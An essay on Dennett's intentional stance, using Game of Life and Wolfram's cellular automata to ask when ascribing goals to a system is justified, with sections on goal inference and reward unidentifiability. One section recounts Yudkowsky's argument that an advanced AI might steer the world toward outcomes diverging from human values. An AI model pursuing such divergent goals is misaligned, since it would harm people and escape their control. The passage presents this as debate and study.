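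Scientists make the same trade when they use Newton's mechanics where Einstein's would be more accurate. Dennett thinks we make it whenever we explain people by their beliefs and desires.

### A chess player made of cells

Since Life can run any program, some configuration of cells can play chess against itself. Dennett estimates its size using the writer William Poundstone's figure of about 10¹³ cells for a self-reproducing machine that contains a universal computer. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Anyone far enough away to view the whole pattern would see only a haze, like a galaxy.

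An observer can describe this configuration in at least four ways:

| Description | What the observer keeps track of | How to predict | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | which cells are live | apply the rule to every cell at every tick | nothing |
| Gliders and eaters | moving and stationary shapes | use the known results of collisions | stray debris |
| Turing machine | symbols on the tape and the machine's state | look up the next instruction | debris that breaks the machine |
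| Chess player | the position on the board | find the best move | debris, or a program that plays badly |

The descriptions differ in what they treat as an object, as the two accounts of the eater's collision did. The Turing machine's symbols and the chess pieces are harder to see than gliders, because an observer needs a scheme for matching streams of gliders to symbols, and symbols to moves. With that scheme, someone who expects White's rook to take the queen can also predict which glider stream will emerge from the haze.

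Predicting the move from the cells would mean following a few trillion of them for a few hundred thousand ticks, which is something like 10¹⁸ updates. A competent chess player could find a likely move in his head. The comparison is a little unfair, since someone has to discover the interpretation scheme first, and that could take years. But they only have to discover it once, and can then use it for every move of every game.

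The chess description is no more accurate than the physical one. Life's rule is completely known, nothing is hidden and the physical stance never makes a mistake. Ignorance of the physics therefore can't be why we use the chess description, though we might suspect it is the only reason we talk about people's aims in ordinary life. If the chess description and the cell-by-cell prediction give different moves, the cell-by-cell prediction is right. Dennett accepts that physical predictions overrule predictions from design, which overrule predictions from aims. But the more authoritative stance takes more work to use, usually more than anyone can do.

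For the same reason, the test of the shorter description can't justify the chess description by itself. Listing every cell at every tick would take about 10¹⁸ bits, while the starting configuration and Conway's rule reproduce the same history exactly from about 10¹³. The history therefore passes the test without any reference to chess, and so would the history of a grid that started at random. The chess player is different because a method that needs much less computation also predicts it well, which is the point of the story about Jones and Brown.

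The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so superior that scientists will stop describing people in terms of beliefs. Dennett replies that a more accurate theory may be too cumbersome to replace one that is easier to use. The chess player in Life is an extreme example, because we already have the perfect lower-level theory of it, but anyone playing against it would still think about checkmate.

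### Rule 30 and the lone glider

Rule 30 also passes the test of the shorter description. The first billion cells of its centre column take a billion bits to list, but "run rule 30 from one black cell and read down the middle" specifies them all. *Real Patterns* makes the same point about the random number generators built into computers. A short subroutine reproduces all of their output, so it only seems random.

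This pattern is just the rule itself, though, and using it means running the automaton. A gambler who can't do that has no basis for choosing a colour. Wolfram's count of the first billion cells has 50,076 more black than white, so someone who bet a pound on black every time at even odds would have finished £50,076 ahead. A gain or loss of around £30,000 would be ordinary with a fair coin, so this gain is well within the range of luck. As we saw, saying that the rule "tries to look random" doesn't help the gambler either.

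There could still be a shortcut, and by Dennett's definition an undiscovered pattern is as real as any other. But a shortcut need not involve wanting anything. Rule 150 has one that depends on how many zeros a binary number ends in, and calling that an aim would tell us nothing more about the column.

A glider alone on the grid is much more predictable. After four million ticks it will be a million cells further down and a million further right. Working this out takes one division, whereas following the glider cell by cell would take about a hundred million updates. The shortcut never fails, so the moving glider is a real pattern by any of Dennett's standards.

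Saying that the glider "wants to go down and to the right" predicts nothing beyond its known motion, just as ascribing desires to a lectern predicts nothing new about the lectern. Ascribing an aim to the glider would be worthwhile if it went around obstacles or resumed its course after a collision. It does neither, and an eater in the right place destroys it.

### Are the patterns in the eye of the beholder?

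The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who were such good physicists that they could predict everything we do, particle by particle. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. Whether we have beliefs would then seem to depend on who is observing us and how clever they are. Dennett's 1971 paper is open to this objection because he says there that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it.

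Dennett argued in 1981 that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares by telephone. They miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

This reply is convincing for the chess player in Life. Engineers could build the same player from many different arrangements of gliders and eaters, and every version would take the queen in the same position. That generalisation is true however fast an observer can compute. An observer who could run the whole grid in an instant could predict everything on it without considering chess, but a complete record of the cells in one version would not show that the other versions make the same move.

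Dennett also has to explain why the intentional stance is better than astrology, whose followers see patterns everywhere too. His test is again whether people can make money by betting on the patterns. He observes that some people have got rich by selling astrological patterns, but nobody has by betting on them.

The observer still has some choice. Jones and Brown might both interpret a woman named Ella and predict her well over many years, yet disagree about certain important decisions. Each would attribute his own failures to noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. McCarthy expected such cases to be rare. He compared interpretation to breaking a cipher, where two different solutions almost never fit unless the message is very short. A simple automaton is like a very short message, so it isn't surprising that "all on" and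 "all cells alike" fit the ring under rule 254 equally well. On Dennett's view, we needn't assume that one of them is the ring's true goal.

### Does something inside have to match?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a stricter condition than Dennett. He held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match them, rather like sentences written in a private language. On this view, the order we see in behaviour imperfectly reflects a more exact order in the brain.

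Dennett replies with a second set of pictures. The first shows black dots clustered around five centres and thinning out gradually on either side. A program then repeatedly picks three dots, one above another, and gives all three the colour of the majority. This produces fairly sharp edges, and the result resembles the five black squares, although the program has no instruction to make ten black dots followed by ten white. Someone who looks closely at where the edges fall can tell the two sets of pictures apart, but "five black squares" may still be the best short description of both.

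A system's behaviour might likewise fit a tidy set of beliefs even if the system contains no tidy copy of them. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, though they are not written down anywhere in the bird. *True Believers* separates two claims. Dennett considers it beyond serious doubt that people's behaviour has a pattern describable in terms of belief and desire. He treats it as a further hypothesis that a similar pattern in the brain produces that behaviour. He expected some loose version of this hypothesis to prove correct, but he did not think it had to be.

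In Life we could check both whether a configuration plays good chess and whether it represents its goal. A few games would establish the first. For the second, we could search its cells for stored scores that guide its choice of move. Fodor would want to see something like these scores before he called the goal real, while Dennett would be satisfied by the good play alone.

Looking inside a program is also useful in practice. McCarthy thought that Dennett credited chess programs with richer minds than they had. The programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. None could represent the thought that a weak black pawn might let White cramp Black's position, and McCarthy blamed many of their mistakes on this limitation. Someone who knew how the programs worked could have expected those mistakes, which would have surprised an opponent who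 assumed ideal rationality.

### Triangles that chase and fight

People readily see intentions, even where there are none. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a door. They showed it to 34 students and asked them only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people and in two cases birds. The remaining student wrote about triangles and rectangles, but she called the large triangle "he" near the end.

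The interpretations were also very similar. The experimenters told a second group of 36 to see the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman. Many of these interpretations came from simple features of the movement. When the large triangle touched the small one and stopped, and the small one moved off in the same direction, viewers saw the large triangle hit the small one. The door never moved without a shape touching it, so viewers always saw the shape as opening the door.

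The shapes were pieces of cardboard that someone moved slightly between exposures. If nearly everyone sees a bully in a cardboard triangle, our readiness to see hunger in an eater or purpose in a glider is poor evidence that either exists. The same goes for simple organisms. Johnson-Laird remarks in *Dennett's Ark* that when a single-celled paramecium bumps into something and backs away, it seems natural to suppose that it has decided to change course.

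Dennett can reply that his criterion is successful prediction, not how natural a description feels. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, distinguishes two cases. We can say that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen as a mere way of talking, or we can attribute beliefs and desires to it and expect it to act rationally on them. Only the second is the intentional stance. Heider and Simmel's students described a film they had already seen twice, so their descriptions didn't test any predictions.

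Other experiments do involve expectations. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), infants watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. When the small circle still jumped after the obstacle was removed, infants of nine and twelve months looked longer, which suggests that they had seen reaching the large circle as its goal and expected it to go straight there.

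The 1944 film is a harder case for Dennett, because talking about aims does shorten the description. Heider and Simmel wrote that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the disc, explaining that a purely geometrical account would be too complicated to follow. The film therefore contains a real pattern by the test of the shorter description, but the aims that produced it belonged to the people who moved the cardboard shapes, not to the shapes themselves.

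The difference appears if we change something. If an editor painted the disc into another corner of the house, the large triangle would still rush at the corner where the disc used to be. In the Life chess player, we could alter the glider stream that encodes White's last move so that it encodes a different legal move. Black's reply will change to suit the new position if the cells are running a chess program, but will stay the same if they are replaying a recorded game.

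## Wolfram on purpose in cellular automata, and Yudkowsky's disagreement

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram asks how we could tell whether a cellular automaton we had found was made for a purpose, whereas Dennett starts with a system that someone wants to predict. Wolfram raises the question while discussing extraterrestrial intelligence, where there is no maker to ask. He concludes that we can often make a good guess, but can never be certain from the behaviour alone. He has since described goals as something peculiarly human. In 2024 he argued for four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks it matters little whether a machine "wants" anything if it reliably steers the world towards a particular outcome.

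### Mechanism or purpose

Wolfram holds that we can describe any system either by its mechanism or by a purpose, and that we choose purpose when it seems simpler. Usually this means we have noticed a simple constraint that the system always satisfies. Wolfram (2017), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, gives the example of a falling rock. We can say that it follows a law of motion, or that it achieves the "goal" of reaching a state of lower potential energy.

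Wolfram notes in *Teleology* that something like purpose has always been common in physics. The principle of least action, from the mid-1700s, picks out the path a body takes by comparing whole paths instead of working forward from moment to moment. Wolfram wants to remove purpose from the study of nature more thoroughly than traditional science has. A cellular automaton suits this aim because its rule determines the next step without reference to where the steps lead.

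Dennett also links aims to shorter descriptions, but he thinks a pattern is real even if nobody has found it. For Wolfram, whether a description counts as simple depends on what the observer already knows. The digits of π have a simple description in traditional mathematics, but probably not outside it. In *Possible purposes*, Wolfram infers that someone who didn't know that mathematics and found a machine producing the digits would be unlikely to think it had a meaningful purpose. He thinks rule 30's centre column would likewise seem a sensible thing to produce only to someone used to studying simple programs. Dennett could reply that this limitation is the observer's, and that the machine is producing π either way.

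Our impressions of purpose are unreliable for much the same reason. The local coherence of Rule 110's moving structures reminds people of engineering. Rule 30 is just as busy, but nothing in it seems coherent enough to achieve anything. Yet it performs a sophisticated computation that people have put to use. Wolfram observes that even with human-made objects from an unfamiliar field, we find it hard to tell functional features from ornamental or ceremonial ones.

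If we have a particular purpose in mind, we can ask how much the system does that is irrelevant to it. Starting from one black cell, rule 254 makes a solid black triangle that widens by one cell on each side at every step. Rule 30's pattern widens at the same rate, but much more happens inside it. If someone had set up one of the two to make an evenly growing pattern, rule 254 would be the better guess, because little of what it does is irrelevant to that purpose.

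### Doubling the width of a pattern

Wolfram then considers a task that is more like engineering. The input is a row of *n* coloured cells on a white background, and the last cell has a different colour to mark the end. The automaton has to turn this into a row of 2*n* cells, all of one colour. Wolfram, in *Doubling rules*, gives the number of steps that three designs need:

| Design | Colours | How it works | Steps for width *n* | Steps for width 100 |
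|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 6 | one operation after another, like traditional engineering | 2*n*² + *n* | 20,100 |
| (b) | 4 | many operations in parallel | 3*n* | 300 |
| (c) | 3 | found by a search | 3*n* − 1 | 299 |

Three cells in three colours have 27 possible arrangements, so a three-colour rule is a list of 27 answers, and there are 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987 such lists. Wolfram in effect searched all of them and found 4,277 that double their input, or about one in 1.8 billion. Design (c) is the fastest. Its number, 5407067979, is its list of answers read as a base-3 numeral. Here it doubles a row of three, with dots for white cells:

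```
start      1 1 2 . . .
update 1   1 2 1 1 . .
update 2   2 2 . 1 . .
update 3   1 . 1 2 . .
update 4   2 . 2 1 1 .
update 5   1 1 1 . 1 .
update 6   1 1 1 . 2 .
update 7   1 1 1 1 1 1
```

The last row then stays as it is. The eight rows here match 3*n* − 1 because Wolfram's formulas count the starting row as the first step. From the second update to the sixth, the row has a hole in it. Few engineers would begin widening a block by making a hole, and Wolfram remarks that some of the successful rules look more like things found in nature than like artefacts. Most of the successful rules take a number of steps roughly proportional to the width, but one needs 2(*n*² − *n* + 1), which is 19,802 for a width of 100 and nearly as slow as design (a).

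A finished block on a white background has to stay unchanged, which fixes six of a rule's 27 entries in advance. That leaves 3²¹ rules to search, or about ten billion, the figure Wolfram gives in *Searching*. The number of different solutions is also below 4,277, because up to six of a rule's 27 entries are never used with the inputs Wolfram chose. Several of the successful rules therefore behave identically on those inputs, and we couldn't tell which one was running by watching it double them.

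### The rule that fails at 24

Rule 1340716537107 agrees with the fastest rule in 19 of its 27 entries. It turns a row of three into a row of six in ten updates and doubles every width correctly up to 23, but fails at 24. Wolfram gives it as an example of the "subtle bugs" such rules can have.

Every cell follows the same table at 24 as before, so the mechanism has not malfunctioned. A complete description of the rule's behaviour would cover every width and contain no failures. The result at 24 is a bug only if the rule was supposed to double 24 as well, and nothing in the table shows that it was.

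The rule doesn't double the width at 24, so we have to decide whether the rule or the description "it doubles the width" is at fault. One could argue that the rule is really doubling, imperfectly, because this description is so much simpler than any that makes an exception for 24. That simplicity is a good reason to expect doubling at 24, but it doesn't settle which is at fault when the expectation is wrong. Astronomers fault the prediction when a planet departs from its predicted orbit, whereas we fault a calculator that gives the wrong sum, because people made it to add.

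The standard in this case came from Wolfram's search. Rule 1340716537107 did not meet it, but that does not make the rule defective, because nobody made it to double anything. If an engineer built the rule into a device that relied on doubling, the device would have a bug in the ordinary sense.

In 2017 Wolfram said that machines already operate in ways we can't immediately foresee, and that this is what bugs are all about. But behaviour that is hard to foresee is a bug only if someone wanted a different result. Nobody can foresee the next cell of rule 30's centre column without running the rule, yet no cell in that column is a bug, because nobody wanted it to be a different colour.

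The failure also shows that a run of successes establishes little about untested widths. A searcher who stopped at width 20 would have listed this rule as a doubler, though its behaviour up to that point fits "doubles every width" and "doubles every width below 24" equally well.

### Is a purposeful system the smallest one for its task?

Rule 254 seems made for even growth because it does little else. This suggests a more exact test. Perhaps we can recognise that a system was made for a purpose if it is the minimal system that achieves that purpose. Wolfram takes this proposal seriously but finds it hard to apply.

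The test fails for most things that people make. Of the three featured doublers, design (a) is the one we would expect from traditional engineering, and it uses the most colours and by far the most steps. Wolfram expects more advanced technology to come closer to the minimum, but its products would then resemble the rules his search found, some of which don't look like artefacts at all. The test would therefore work best for makers with technology far more advanced than ours, whose work we would be least likely to recognise by eye.

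"Minimal" can also mean different things. Rules 222 and 254 make exactly the same black triangle from a single black cell, because their tables differ only for a white cell between two black ones, which never occurs in a solid triangle. Rule 222 is minimal in the sense of having the lowest number, but rule 254 has the better claim to being the easiest to state, since it is just "turn black if you or a neighbour is black".

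A minimal rule can even fail the earlier test of doing nothing extraneous. In *Minimal cellular automata for sequences*, Wolfram looks for the lowest-numbered rules that produce a given sequence down their centre column. In these rules, each cell responds to two neighbours on either side. For the sequence in which black cells occur at a separation of 15, the lowest-numbered rule goes through 350 steps of complex activity away from the column. An observer who applied that test would say that the rule was made for some other purpose.

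Wolfram points out that finding the minimum can also be arbitrarily difficult. To show that no smaller rule does the job, we have to know what all the smaller rules do, and if they are computationally irreducible there may be no quick way to find out. Wolfram could search the three-colour rules only because there are so few of them. With four colours there are 4⁶⁴ rules, about 3 × 10³⁸, so nobody could check all the alternatives to design (b) one at a time.

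Establishing that a rule was minimal would make it more likely that someone had made it for that task, but a search that involved no purpose could also have produced it. Wolfram's own search went through the possibilities and kept those that worked, and he thinks it not all that unlikely that such a straightforward process could occur in nature.

### Goals as something human

Wolfram's later remarks about machines that think depend on what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. As he explains in *Intelligence in the Universe*, the principle implies that a vast range of systems, including some with very simple rules, perform equally sophisticated computations. If that is right, better computation doesn't set brains apart from the rest of nature. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, Wolfram (2016) defends the phrase "the weather has a mind of its own" because moving air may perform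 computations as intricate as a brain's.

Wolfram thinks the difference lies in history. Our purposes come from our biology, psychology and culture, and a box on a desk that thought as well as any brain would not intrinsically have them. People invent goals, and machines can increasingly carry them out. He calls goals "uniquely human" and says it almost makes no sense to ask what a machine's goal is, though we may have given it one when we built it. Our purposes also depend on when we live. A thousand years ago, spending an hour walking on a treadmill would have seemed crazy.

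Wolfram makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. The first is that talk of goals is an optional way of describing anything, including brains. In 2017 he said that we can describe a brain as just following its rules. The second is that humans have goals and machines don't. If the first claim is true, a person's goals are no more intrinsic than a falling rock's. The second makes more sense as a claim that a machine with a different history wouldn't share our goals. But that history could give it different goals, and Wolfram's argument doesn't rule that out.

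### Does a machine have to want anything?

Yudkowsky and Wolfram discussed this in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), a podcast episode of more than four hours. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and argues that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, mainly because its goals may diverge from human values. According to MIRI's notice of the episode (2025), he objects even to the phrase "AI risk", since nobody would call an asteroid heading straight for Earth "asteroid risk". Wolfram acknowledged some danger but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the kind of goal-directed behaviour Yudkowsky fears. An hour and a half in, they discussed whether it is anthropomorphic to talk about an AI's motives, and they later spent about twenty minutes on explanations by purpose and by mechanism.

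Yudkowsky and Wolfram had disagreed in a similar way earlier, about the value of human life. *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the exchange from an AI-generated transcript. Yudkowsky said that the universe gets a little darker whenever someone is shot or dies of old age, "even though the atoms are still doing their atom things". Wolfram replied: "Viscerally, I agree with you. Scientifically, I have a bit of a hard time." Yudkowsky thought that an accurate account of the atoms leaves out something that matters. Wolfram doubted that science could establish this, and added that ethics is about how humans feel.

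The essay claims that Wolfram accepts only theories with no mental terms in them. It argues that this is a mistake, because we constantly predict other people by asking what we would do in their place, and the predictions are accurate enough to rely on in daily life. The claim about Wolfram seems too strong. He has said for years that explaining a system by its purpose is legitimate and sometimes simpler, but he resists the idea that such an explanation is the true one. The essay's own method is also limited, because asking "what would I do?" is no help with rule 110, and the essay concedes that we could not model a superintelligent machine very well as a copy of ourselves.

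Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether we say a system "wants" something. He cares whether it steers events into a narrow set of outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely. Someone who loses to a chess program has still lost, even if the program didn't want to win and was "only following rules". A commenter on the LessWrong essay similarly argued that an AI needs only some dangerous capabilities to be a safety concern, whether or not anyone has settled what a mind is.

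Wolfram eventually engaged with the argument in these terms, asking where an unintended goal might come from in a trained system and whether an arbitrary goal would usually be deadly if something powerful pursued it. The New Savanna blogger had expected the two men mostly to talk past each other, but found that they understood one another by the fourth hour of the episode (*Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk*, 2024).

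### Measuring steering in bits

Yudkowsky had already proposed a way to put a number on steering, in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. We first rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst. We then count how many are at least as good as the one that actually occurred:

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

The answer is in bits, and each extra bit means the system has hit a target half the size. "Good" refers only to the ranking, not to morals.

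Take the ring of 20 cells under rule 254 again, and suppose we rank its 2²⁰ possible states by how many cells are on, with more being better:

| Final state | States at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| all 20 on | 1 | 20 bits |
| 19 on | 21 | 15.6 bits |
| 18 on | 211 | 12.3 bits |
| 10 on | 616,666 | 0.8 bits |
| none on | 1,048,576 | 0 bits |

The ring ends with every cell on, so it scores the full 20 bits. If we rank states with fewer cells on as better, the same final state is the worst and scores zero. If we want all the cells to be alike, the full ring and the empty ring tie for first place and the score is 19 bits. The ring behaves the same way under all three rankings.

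The measure is worthless if we may choose the ranking after seeing the outcome. We could run rule 30 on the same ring for a thousand steps, see where it ends up and put that state first. Rule 30 would then score 20 bits as well, and so would twenty tossed coins if we put their result first. With a ranking fixed beforehand, and no ties, the chance that the coins would score *k* bits or more is 1 in 2*ᵏ*, which for 20 bits is about one in a million.

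Choosing the ranking beforehand isn't quite enough for a deterministic system. Someone could run rule 30 on Monday, write down a ranking with the final state on top, and run it again from the same start on Tuesday. The ranking has to come from somewhere other than the run it scores, and the system should also score well on it from other starting states. Rule 254 meets this second requirement, because it scores 20 bits from every start except the empty ring. Rule 30 doesn't, because rotating its starting state by one cell rotates the final state too. Unless that final state looks the same after some rotation, at least 19 in 20 starts will miss it.

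A system can score high without being clever. A ring of 100 cells under rule 254 scores 100 bits with the same eight-entry table, while Wolfram's search, whose target only one rule in 1.8 billion meets, scores about 31. The score depends on how small the target is compared with all the possibilities, not on how hard it was to hit. Yudkowsky treats intelligence as something further, which requires a system to optimise efficiently and across many kinds of problem, whereas rule 254 can only fill rings.

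The ranking used to measure steering in this way doesn't have to be the machine's own. People can rank outcomes by how much they would mind them, and ask how likely a system is to produce the worst ones. If the system is irreducible, we may have to run it to find out. Yudkowsky's case depends on there being many systems whose outcome we can predict without predicting the steps that lead to it, as when a beginner playing a grandmaster can't guess the moves but knows who will win.

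## Why some objective can always be found

Rule 30 can get the maximum score on Yudkowsky's measure if we choose the ranking after seeing the run, and the same method works on almost any system. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved that for every deterministic system there is some goal that its behaviour serves better than any other behaviour would. They were trying to formalise a version of Dennett's idea, and their proof doesn't depend on what the system is.

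### A behaviour and an imagined world

The argument starts with an observer who knows a system's *policy*, meaning the output it gives after each possible history of inputs. The observer then imagines a world for the system to act in. At each step, this world takes in the system's output, sends back an input, and may register a success. The system does not observe these successes. Its policy is *optimal* for the imagined world if no other policy has a higher chance of at least one success.

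The imagined world represents both a goal and a set of beliefs. Suppose a robot turns left at a junction. This would be optimal in a world where an apple lies to the left and success means reaching it, so we can say that the robot wants the apple and believes it is on the left. Turning left would also be optimal in a world where the apple lies to the right and success means avoiding it, so we can also say that the robot dislikes apples and believes there is one on the right. The apple's real location doesn't matter, because an agent can have false beliefs. McGregor and colleagues allow both descriptions and regard the choice between them as part of taking the intentional stance.

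Every system is optimal for some objective. If the imagined world registers a success whatever the system does, every policy is optimal for it. Only some policies are *uniquely* optimal for some world, meaning that every other policy does worse there. These are exactly the deterministic policies, which always give the same output after the same history.

A random policy can't be uniquely optimal. If a robot tosses a coin to decide between left and right, its chance of success is the average of its chances from always going left and from always going right. At least one of these must be as high as the average, so always going that way is at least as good as tossing the coin.

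For a given deterministic policy, the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) constructs a world in which that policy is the only best one. The world sends its inputs at random. Each step has a three-in-four chance of success as long as the system has done exactly what the policy prescribes, but after a single departure, success is no longer possible. A system that keeps to the policy is bound to succeed eventually, since the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. Any other policy must depart from the prescribed one after some history, and that history may occur without a success along the way. A system that always makes its first mistake at the tenth step, for example, has about a one-in-a-million chance of never succeeding, so it does slightly worse than one that keeps to the policy.

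### What a rule 30 cell "wants"

We can treat a single rule 30 cell as a system of this kind, with its own colour as the output and its two neighbours' colours as the inputs. Rule 30 is deterministic, so the theorem applies.

In the world the proof builds for the cell, the neighbours change colour at random, and the cell must always become left XOR (self OR right), which is rule 30. We can therefore say that the cell wants to follow this rule and believes that one wrong colour would permanently ruin its chances. A rule 30 cell is certain to succeed in this world. A rule 150 cell that starts black succeeds with probability 201/208, or about 97 per cent. It can fail because it breaks rule 30 whenever it and its right neighbour are both black. In the world built for rule 150, these probabilities are swapped.

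We got this goal by copying out the rule, so we haven't discovered what each cell is for. Stating the goal takes the whole rule plus the random neighbours, the chance of success and the penalty. The intentional description is therefore longer than the behavioural one, and it lets us predict nothing more. The beliefs it attributes to the cell are also false, because in a real row the neighbours' colours depend partly on the cell's own, and no cell ever gets its colour wrong. Dennett's lectern, which "wants" to stay where it is, is a simpler case of a goal copied from behaviour.

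Copying a goal from a system's behaviour also means that nothing the system does can count as a mistake. The doubling rule fails at width 24, for example, but a goal copied from its behaviour would include that failure.

An objective can still be found if we require the beliefs to change sensibly over time. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an imagined world, then after each step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that world. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, but also assumes there has been no success so far, because only one success is needed and the system's choices don't matter after it. The rule 30 cell meets this requirement. After each step, we ascribe to it the belief that any departure from what a cell of its new colour should do will be fatal.

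### A reward that fits every behaviour

A practical version of the problem arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program observes an agent and tries to infer its *reward function*, the rule that gives each state or action a number for the agent to maximise. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with first noticing that a reward of zero everywhere could explain any observed behaviour. If every state is worth the same, all policies earn the same and are therefore optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives the all-zero reward as an example of why the problem has no unique answer.

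Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. Testing an agent in several environments can rule out many other candidate rewards, just as testing the plankton with a lamp could show whether they were following the light or avoiding predators. But no number of tests can rule out a constant reward, because it makes every policy optimal in every environment.

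The constant reward is useless because it fits every behaviour and so predicts nothing. The goal we gave the rule 30 cell fits only one behaviour and predicts all of it, but it is useless too, because we wrote that whole behaviour into the goal. "It wants to win at chess" is more useful than either, because it rules out most of the legal moves in most positions and can be stated with little more than the rules of chess.

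### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its objective if the agent may be irrational. They were interested in machines that would learn what people want by watching what they do, and such machines would have to allow for people's mistakes.

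They explain behaviour by a pair consisting of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and bias. Someone who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Any reward at all can explain any behaviour if we choose the planner to suit it. Some pairs are especially easy to construct, and here are three for a rule 30 cell:

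| What the cell wants | How it chooses its next colour |
|---|---|
| nothing, since every colour is worth 0 | follows the rule regardless |
| 1 point for left XOR (self OR right), 0 for the other colour | picks the colour worth most |
| −1 point for left XOR (self OR right), 0 for the other colour | picks the colour worth least |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies the pair. Suppose someone has found the simplest pair that explains some behaviour. Running its planner on its reward gives the behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the pairs in the table. Specifying any of these pairs therefore never takes a much longer program than specifying the simplest one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so "it wants to win and chooses its moves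 well" is about as simple as "it wants to lose and always picks the move that least helps it lose".

The proof assumes a programming language in which such steps are short. Someone could design a language that gives a favourite explanation a one-symbol name and makes all the others very long, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude this.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the goals people ordinarily ascribe to each other are much more complex than the pairs in the table. An ordinary account of someone's aims and errors has to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, so it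 is unclear what counts as an error. If this argument is right, someone who always preferred the simplest explanation would reject the ordinary one.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the behaviour. This is a problem for McCarthy's comparison with a cipher, because a long enough ciphered message almost never has two solutions, while the pairs in the table still fit the behaviour however long it is observed.

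Some of these pairs may depend on better explanations. Suppose we say that the chess player in Life gets a point for making exactly the moves it makes. We still have to specify the moves, and the shortest way may be to describe a search for moves that lead to checkmate. The trivial goal would then contain the ordinary one, and this seems to me a good reason not to treat it as a serious rival. But it does not rule out the reversed pair, in which the player wants to lose and chooses badly.

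People often agree about one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they make, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Shared assumptions would also explain why almost all of Heider and Simmel's students saw the same cardboard triangle as a bully.

### Asking more of what is inside

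The results so far concern only outward behaviour, but *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) also covers a system's internal states. An interpretation in this sense assigns each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities about something outside the system. Whenever an input changes the state, the new state's belief must be the old one updated on that input by Bayes' rule.

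One of their examples amounts to a counter that goes up by one for each head and down by one for each tail. We can interpret it as working out which of two coins someone is tossing, one that lands heads three times in four or one that lands heads one time in four. When the counter stands at *k*, the odds in favour of the first coin are 3*ᵏ* to 1. A head is three times as likely from the first coin as from the second, so each head should triple the odds, and raising *k* by one triples them.

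We can interpret the counter equally well if the coins land heads nine times in ten and one time in ten, with odds of 9ᵏ to 1 at a count of *k*. A count of two then means almost 99 per cent confidence in the first coin, compared with 90 per cent on the original interpretation, and nothing in the counter favours either interpretation. Virgo and colleagues describe another machine, which keeps separate counts of heads and tails. We can interpret it as choosing between the two original coins or as estimating the unknown bias of a single coin. After three heads and a tail, the probability of another head is 70 per cent on the first interpretation and 67 per cent on the second, if all biases were treated as equally likely at the start.

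Some systems do fail the test. If a finite machine can jump from any state to any other on any input, the only consistent interpretation gives it the same belief in every state. This holds even if the jumps are extremely unlikely, as long as they are possible.

Deterministic cellular automata have no such random jumps, and the rule 30 cell passes the test easily. We can imagine a hidden lamp that starts out the same colour as the cell and changes by rule 30 in response to the same two neighbours, and interpret the cell's colour as complete certainty that the lamp is that colour. The cell and the lamp always change in the same way, so the certainty remains justified. The lamp doesn't have to exist, because Virgo and colleagues require beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true.

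Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the test to goals. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent acts on a world it can't fully see and collects rewards. A system solves a POMDP if its states stand for properly updated beliefs and its output in each state is the best action given that belief and the reward. Their example system stores a number between 0 and 1, which we can interpret as the probability of a hidden condition. It switches actions when the number passes 0.1188, the optimal threshold in a decision problem that had already been solved.

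The rule 30 cell passes this test too. If it earns a point for being the same colour as the lamp, it always takes the best action, because it is always that colour. But we could also say that the lamp is always the opposite colour and the cell's objective is to be different from it.

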